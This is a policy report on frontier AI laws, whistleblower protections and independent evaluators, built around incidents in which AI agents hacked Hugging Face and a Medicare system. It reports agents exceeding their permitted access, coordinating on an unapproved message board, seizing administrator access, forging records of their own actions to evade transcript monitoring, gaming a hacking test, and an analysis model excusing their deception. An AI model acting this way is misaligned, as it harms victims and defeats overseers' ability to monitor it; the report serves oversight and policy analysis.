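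None of this would have exposed Anthropic's intrusions or the Medicare break-in any earlier, because the companies found those only by searching old records. A rule requiring companies to search their records of agent tests regularly, and to report how much of them they had checked, would have been useful in those cases.

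## What the law makes developers disclose, and how it protects staff who speak

California has required the largest AI developers to disclose some safety information since January 2026, but the law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone when its agents broke into Hugging Face that July. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from an American think tank, groups the three state laws together because all three rely on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union has its own rules, which are stricter in several ways.

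### What each law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer.

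Large developers have most of the duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

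When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must consider the risks of using its models internally too, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of those risks. The confidential summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer picks.

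Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of it with California's definitions, as the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still tougher than SB 53 in a few places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they need the regulator's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write detailed rules and charge developers for its running costs.

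The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company puts on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also place models below the threshold in this category if they are capable enough. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out in detail how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

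| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework, and a risk summary at release | The same | Summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| What the regulator gets | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The same | Full safety framework, a report on each model, and incident reports |
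| Who the regulator is | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

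Both state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers can be fined. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no fine under either law.

### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Three of its four categories require that harm has already occurred: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The agents hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

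The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke that deception. People could disagree about whether agents that organised themselves on an unapproved message board met this description, but reporting such an incident shouldn't depend on settling that disagreement.

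New York's 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because the RAISE Act uses the same four categories. Neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline would have applied to the Medicare break-in either, because no patient came to harm. OpenAI had documented the break-in by August 12 and disclosed it on September 10. If it had been reportable, the report would have been due by August 15 under the 72-hour deadline, or August 27 under the 15-day one.

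The EU Code comes closer, because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and lists cyberattacks as an example of one. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model.

OpenAI has asked California to close the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and was the first major developer to request changes to it. The proposal would plainly have covered the Hugging Face case and probably the Medicare one. It might not have covered the agents' message board in late May, because the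 agents had not yet broken into anything.

Pho reports that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, now thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, was the better choice. It would have made developers set up safety programmes before they trained models costing at least $100 million in computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

### Enforcement so far

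SB 53 lets each developer write its own rules and punishes it for breaking them. In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules at least three times. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promises in its published framework to place each new model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

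OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks. But the older policy has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI's response doesn't address the most important part of the complaint. On the facts Forlini reports, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument. If a court agreed on all three counts, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million under SB 53.

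Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for those fines, and he has so far used other laws against OpenAI. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, and the caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53 (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

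Two disclosures in the complaint are more alarming than anything made public under SB 53. OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though the office uses "lost control" loosely, since OpenAI evidently regained it. The complaint also alleges that swarms of experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Bonta accuses the company of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

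These are one side's allegations, and no court has tested them yet. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for withholding some documents from a prosecutor who was about to sue it. Still, the number 80 came out because a state official demanded information. A reporting duty defined as narrowly as SB 53's would not have required OpenAI to disclose it.

Members of the public also can't see how well the reporting system works. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law because they could help attackers. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York's office will do so from 2028. Until California's first totals appear, there is no official count of how many reports it has received. That first annual report will deserve a careful reading if, as Ziosi (2026) argues in the Carnegie Endowment report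 *Trust but Verify*, California's choices in implementing the law will affect how the rest of the country and the world govern AI.

### Powerful models below the threshold

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This is a problem for the two state laws, because a model below that threshold isn't a "frontier model" under either of them, however capable it is.

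A large model can stay under the American threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token of text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is 90% of the American threshold and nine times the European one.

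Both state laws count the computation used for the first training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If the developer of this model used another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. The EU counts in a similar way, but a recital to the AI Act also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, which the state laws don't mention. This could matter when a company uses a very large model to write training material for a smaller one, since most of the computation may come from the larger model.

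Suppose a Claude model comes to 9 × 10^25 operations by all these methods. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had ever trained or begun to train a bigger model, but most of its duties apply only to its frontier models.

| Question about the model | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company report on its risks at release? | No | No | Yes, to the AI Office |
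| Must it report serious incidents? | Encouraged, not required | No | Yes, once it is on the European market |
| Must it report risks from purely internal use? | No | No | Mostly no |
| Does the law protect staff who warn of a catastrophic danger? | Yes, for some staff | No, but general labour law may | Yes, if they report a breach of the Act |

Unlike SB 53's other provisions, those on staff refer to foundation models, meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models of any size. A safety researcher at Anthropic could therefore warn the attorney general about a model even if the company doesn't have to report on it to the state.

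The EU's AI Act leaves a gap for models that developers use only internally. It generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and a recital exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps to run ChatGPT might not qualify for the recital's exemption, but one that only does research on its successor could well qualify, and that is the use that worries people who fear recursive self-improvement. The state laws cover internal use, but only for models over their threshold, so a powerful internal model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train could fall outside all three laws.

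Anthropic publishes long safety reports for its models whether or not a law requires them, so the gap may have done the public little harm so far. But as developers learn to get more from each operation, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. Outsiders also can't easily tell which models are covered. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation have usually been too high.

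California's legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition, and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets it. One advantage of counting operations is that a company knows before training whether its model will meet the definition. A better rule might keep that count as a first trigger and add a second based on test results. The Commission can already do something similar by designating a capable model that falls below its own threshold.

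### Fines and the value of a lead

To deter a company, a fine has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. In the earlier example, a two-month head start was worth $200 million, so three weeks would be worth about $70 million at the same rate. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even a company that was certain to be caught would come out about $69 million ahead if it were fined for a single violation. To cancel the gain, the attorney general would have to prove about 70 separate violations under SB 53, or 24 under the RAISE Act.

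SB 53 can fine only companies with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 18 hours of revenue for even the smallest of them. New York's original bill would have been a somewhat stronger deterrent, since it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

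The EU's fines can be much larger. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum of 3% is $600 million. If the Commission were sure to impose the maximum, a 12% chance of detection would be enough to cancel out the $70 million gain. It is unclear whether the Commission will use this power against an American company. It has had the power for only four months and has never imposed a large fine on an AI developer, so it may find it hard to convince developers that it will.

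A developer that breaks a disclosure law by making a false statement about safety can lose customers and staff as well as being fined, and lawyers can quote the statement against it. These risks beyond the fine are probably the main reason developers comply with SB 53. They are weakest for the confidential reports on internal models, because customers and staff never see those reports.

### Federal attempts to override the states

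The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". IAPP reports that the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cutting federal broadband money. A later White House policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI, including rules on its development. Lawyers at DWT thought in April that the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

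An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a statute that overrides it, or a court would have to strike it down. SB 53 was still in force in November, when Carnegie published its report on how California was carrying it out. The threat may have shaped the laws anyway, since a narrower statute that matches its neighbours is easier to defend. (California can hardly object to the principle, because SB 53 itself overrides any AI safety rules that the state's own cities and counties adopted from 2025 onwards.)

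The case for one national rule is reasonable, because a company that suffers a serious incident may soon have to check it against three or more definitions, each with its own reporting deadline. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let the state's regulator accept reports made under a federal standard instead, as long as that standard is at least roughly as strict. The danger is that a federal law removes the state rules and puts little or nothing in their place, which could end SB 53's protection for staff as well as its reporting duties.

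### What staff may report, and to whom

Employees can reveal things that no reporting form covers, such as a manager's decision to skip a test, and they can contradict a misleading form. Whether they do so depends partly on what they could lose by speaking, and in 2024 OpenAI made that potential loss very large.

That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. The agreements also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, and the company released former staff from the promise. The following month, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A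 Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 1047 quotes the letter's argument that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

SB 53 addresses part of the letter. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It also may not retaliate against an employee who does so. These protections apply only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

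The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

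Few people qualify, however. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who builds training systems and happens to see an agent tampering with its logs may not count. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The title slightly overstates the problem, because California's ordinary labour law still protects other employees who report that their employer has broken the law, including SB 53. But they lack the additional protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The text also doesn't make clear whether someone who has already left the company, as Kokotajlo had, still counts as an employee for this purpose.

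New York's RAISE Act has no section on staff, but the state's general labour law protects workers in any job who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. That is a valuable last resort, but it is unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

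Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection across the United States. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would cover employees and contractors who tell federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers about a breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if that failure is legal. It would offer reinstatement and double back pay, and bar employers from making staff sign these rights away.

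### When protection isn't enough

Much of what safety staff worry about is not illegal. Two OpenAI employees, for example, warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Poor monitoring is not an offence in itself, but it would break SB 53 if OpenAI's framework had promised better. How well the law protects such employees therefore depends partly on how much their employer chose to promise, and a vague framework leaves them less to report.

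They could have argued instead that the testing posed a specific and substantial danger, but that would have been hard to establish in advance. Fear about a misaligned model is usually a judgment about probabilities, based on a few strange transcripts and a test that somebody thinks was too easy. The law doesn't settle whether a danger is "specific" if a researcher believes there is a 5% chance that a model will cause a disaster, and few people want to risk their career to find out. Lawmakers could help by protecting any good-faith report by an employee about safety practices at a frontier developer, even if the fear turns out to be wrong.

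Employees may also be protected for reporting a danger to someone who won't or can't stop it. SB 53 might protect the two employees if they went to their executives, but it wouldn't make the executives heed the warning. The Office of Emergency Services can review an incident report and pass it on to other officials, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test. The attorney general can sue, but a lawsuit takes months, and the attorney general would need experts to judge whether the employees were right. New proposals would let the federal government block a model, so staff could report to someone with the power to act in time.

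SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients of protected reports, although in 2026 they often made problems public. The employees who told Axios in November that their companies' strongest models were too dangerous to release probably had little legal protection. Protecting leaks to reporters could help attackers. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be much less risky, because they understand the subject, can keep secrets, and may already have access to the model the employee is worried about.

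### Too weak or too costly

Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Dario Amodei now thinks they are not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued in June 2026 that disclosure had been the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Rules written too early might have missed the real risks and forced companies to do pointless paperwork, whereas disclosure would produce evidence for more precise laws later. He believes that evidence now exists, particularly on hacking, and compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass an inspection before they carry passengers.

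This reasoning is persuasive, but the required disclosures have so far supplied little evidence for stronger rules. The facts that changed the debate in the summer came from voluntary announcements, victims, outside researchers, leaks and a subpoena. The only outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was also voluntary, and Jackson and Ford point out that OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, although the agents' activity began weeks earlier and continued afterwards. A wider definition of an incident would be worth having even if Congress also adopted Amodei's inspections, because inspectors need to know what has already gone wrong.

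Others think the existing duties are a burden. Hochul objected that New York's first bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the White House wants any national standard to be light. According to DWT's advice to clients, a covered company has to assess its risks, keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years, set up systems to detect incidents, and train staff to tell a software bug from a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

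Complying with SB 53 costs companies little, because the law accepts the safety reports that leading developers already publish, and its most demanding duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A stronger complaint is that staff spend time on documents that nobody uses. A summary sent to an emergency services office with no power to respond may waste a safety researcher's week. That is an argument for requiring fewer but more useful disclosures, such as prompt reports of any break-in by a model of any size, which would reduce paperwork and give the public more information.

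## Independent evaluators inside and outside the companies

Under disclosure laws, developers report on themselves. An independent evaluator can test a model or read a company's records and reach a separate conclusion, but only about what the company lets it see. In 2026, evaluators' access ranged from using the same chat interface as any customer to working inside Anthropic's offices.

### What an evaluator can see

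An evaluator with access only to the public product can learn what ordinary users can get a model to do. If the model refuses to write malicious code, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. The evaluator also can't test unreleased models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. People now use models as agents too, and an agent with tools and several days to work may be able to do far more.

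Evaluators learn more from a model with its safeguards removed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block some of what the training fails to stop. Testing a model without these safeguards helps evaluators estimate what a thief could do with it, or what it could do if it acted against its developer. Evaluators sometimes need the safeguards removed just to analyse evidence. When outside researchers used an OpenAI model to analyse the Hugging Face attack, the model's cybersecurity filters hindered their work until OpenAI let them use it without the filters.

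Training records show what the company rewarded a model for, and logs show how the model behaved when nobody was testing it. Cotra raises the concern that a company may simply have taught its model to do well on alignment tests. An evaluator could check for this by looking for similar tests in the training records.

Access to the organisation itself lets an evaluator interview staff, read internal documents and find out whether people follow the safety policy. An engineer could have quickly told an evaluator that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the attack, which no test score would have revealed. Evaluators with inside access can also test the safeguards by attacking them. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. In October, METR did the same at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a nonprofit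 that studies how to keep AI under control. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, and their investigation is the best public example of what outsiders can do with deep but limited access. OpenAI at first planned to have them on its premises for two days in late July. After they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

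The return visits changed the result. On the first two, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, but it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a less accurate account with no way of knowing it.

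With the fuller data, the team established why the agents had attacked and how they had organised themselves. One agent with a large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments to the others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also researched how to forge the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small forgeries. This is a concern for anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading their transcripts.

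The team also checked whether OpenAI had given them a fair sample. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. OpenAI could still have misled them, but it would have been hard to do so by leaving out inconvenient agents.

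Nobody could have read all the messages and transcripts. The message board held about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of longer files, and transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If the average transcript was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 150 hours, and reading all 1,300 would take almost a century of full-time work. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, an OpenAI model that was also running about 5% of the agents in the attack.

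Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team took some time to catch. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and once invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to excuse the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The team didn't notice Sol lying but couldn't rule it out.

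A model from another developer could have checked some of Sol's work. OpenAI would understandably hesitate to send its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's machines. That model would probably analyze the transcripts less well, but it would not have been involved in the events.

### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. It added one of the seven itself, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. (It probably had. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which pushes agents to look for a way to cheat.)

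The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. All three questions were in a proposal for investigating such incidents that METR had published only a day earlier. The investigators also had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its repairs would work, so they could explain what the agents had done in July but not how likely it was to happen again.

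They couldn't run experiments on the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents either. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution after an attack, but nobody outside could then test an explanation by putting the model back in the same situation.

The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it. The team thought agents were unlikely to have altered the record but couldn't rule it out. An evaluator already inside the company could have kept a separate copy from the start.

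OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30. The team paraphrased others. Except where the report notes otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to the conclusions.

The investigators also admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this affected their judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. A ban on fees wouldn't have removed it, because OpenAI hadn't paid them a fee. Evaluators still have a reason to go easy on a company if they need its permission for their next investigation.

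### Evaluators with a desk

Embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside an AI developer with access like an employee's. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them and called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Because they would already be inside the company, they wouldn't have to negotiate over dates after an attack, and they might notice the near miss six weeks earlier.

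On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

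The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. The table compares these terms with what OpenAI offered in the summer.

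| Term | Investigation at OpenAI | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days over three visits | Ongoing |
| Access | Data and interviews on request, for seven agreed questions | Laptops, offices and internal tools |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Comment on redactions | METR could disclose whether anything important was missing | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
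| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such work |
| Removal | Access ended with the agreed work | Anthropic can withdraw access |

The redaction categories, which include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, are much narrower than a right to remove anything confidential. But on November 5, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its heavily redacted assessment of AI research at Anthropic under the older, broader terms. The two sides may have agreed on those terms before the embedded team started. The next few assessments will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

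Inside access has already let METR correct the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite and added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The numbers are almost the same, but readers could easily have taken Anthropic's wording as reassurance.

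METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a larger point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR thought Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

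These disagreements are real, and they suggest that evaluators don't simply approve whatever they see. They were still fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, because METR agreed in November that the risk was low. Disagreement will be harder to accept when an evaluator thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

At that point the company could end the arrangement. In METR's first assessment of agents inside four developers, any of the developers could likewise have pulled out partway through for any reason, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A commitment to embedded evaluators would be worth more if it included a minimum term, a public notice whenever a company removed an evaluator, and a right for evaluators to publish their reasons for leaving.

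### What happens when a company picks its auditor

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

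Evidence from another industry suggests that how a company hires its auditor can matter a great deal. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules for two years and left the rest under the existing ones.

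Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

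The plants responded by cutting average emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues changed the assignment, the pay and the checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

AI evaluation in 2026 had little of this protection. OpenAI chose who would investigate it, and Anthropic chose METR. METR refuses payment, which removes one of the motives the Gujarat auditors had, but it still depends on the company for access. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude-based services. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and it ought to explain how a business partner meets that standard.

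Under rules closer to Gujarat's, a public body would assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. New York's AI office will be able to charge developers for its running costs. A second team would repeat a randomly chosen part of each assessment, such as counting incidents in a sample of logs or measuring how much agent activity the monitors cover.

Repeat checks on evaluators would work less well for AI than for smoke. A technician can accurately measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but two competent evaluators can study the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. Repeat checks would catch an evaluator who misreported facts, but would be much less useful against one who reported the facts accurately and judged them too generously.

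### Lessons from bank supervision

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work full time inside the largest banks. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied the effects of extra supervision. In the United States, supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district than on similar banks in districts that have bigger banks. This let the economists compare banks that were alike except in how much attention they received from supervisors.

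The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans and had less volatile results, without growing more slowly or making less profit. This suggests that oversight need not make a company uncompetitive. But the three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which itself supervises banks, and they measured hours of supervision rather than the effect of having supervisors work inside the bank. The supervisors could also order a bank to change its behaviour, which METR can't do to Anthropic.

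Working closely with a bank can also make supervisors less willing to challenge it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described staff who deferred to the banks, looked for consensus and were afraid to speak up. One person told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks, meaning that supervisors had come to share the views of the people they supervised. This can happen without bribery, because supervisors who depend on a bank's employees for information every day have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with them.

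Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that when supervisors found problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. AI evaluators who can only write reports have less power than those supervisors had.

Rotating evaluators helps prevent them from being captured by the company they oversee. The US nuclear regulator, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, has long limited their postings to seven years. AI changes much faster than nuclear power, so a term of a year or two might suit it better, with only part of the team replaced at a time so that newcomers can learn the company's systems. Evaluators should also report to a supervisor outside the developer who doesn't work alongside its staff every day.

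### How thorough is an audit?

An "independently evaluated" AI system may have been tested for an afternoon through a chatbot or for half a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four grades, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to distinguish such evaluations. AAL-1 gives limited assurance from a short audit of particular systems. From AAL-2 up, auditors spend months with deep access, interview staff, and examine security and governance as well as models. AAL-4 gives very high assurance, with continuous checks meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

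The investigation at OpenAI was far too short and narrow to meet AAL-2, however good the investigators were. METR's team at Anthropic could in principle meet AAL-2 if it stays for months and gets what it asks for. AAL-4 would matter most to governments that don't trust each other, and no company is close to meeting it.

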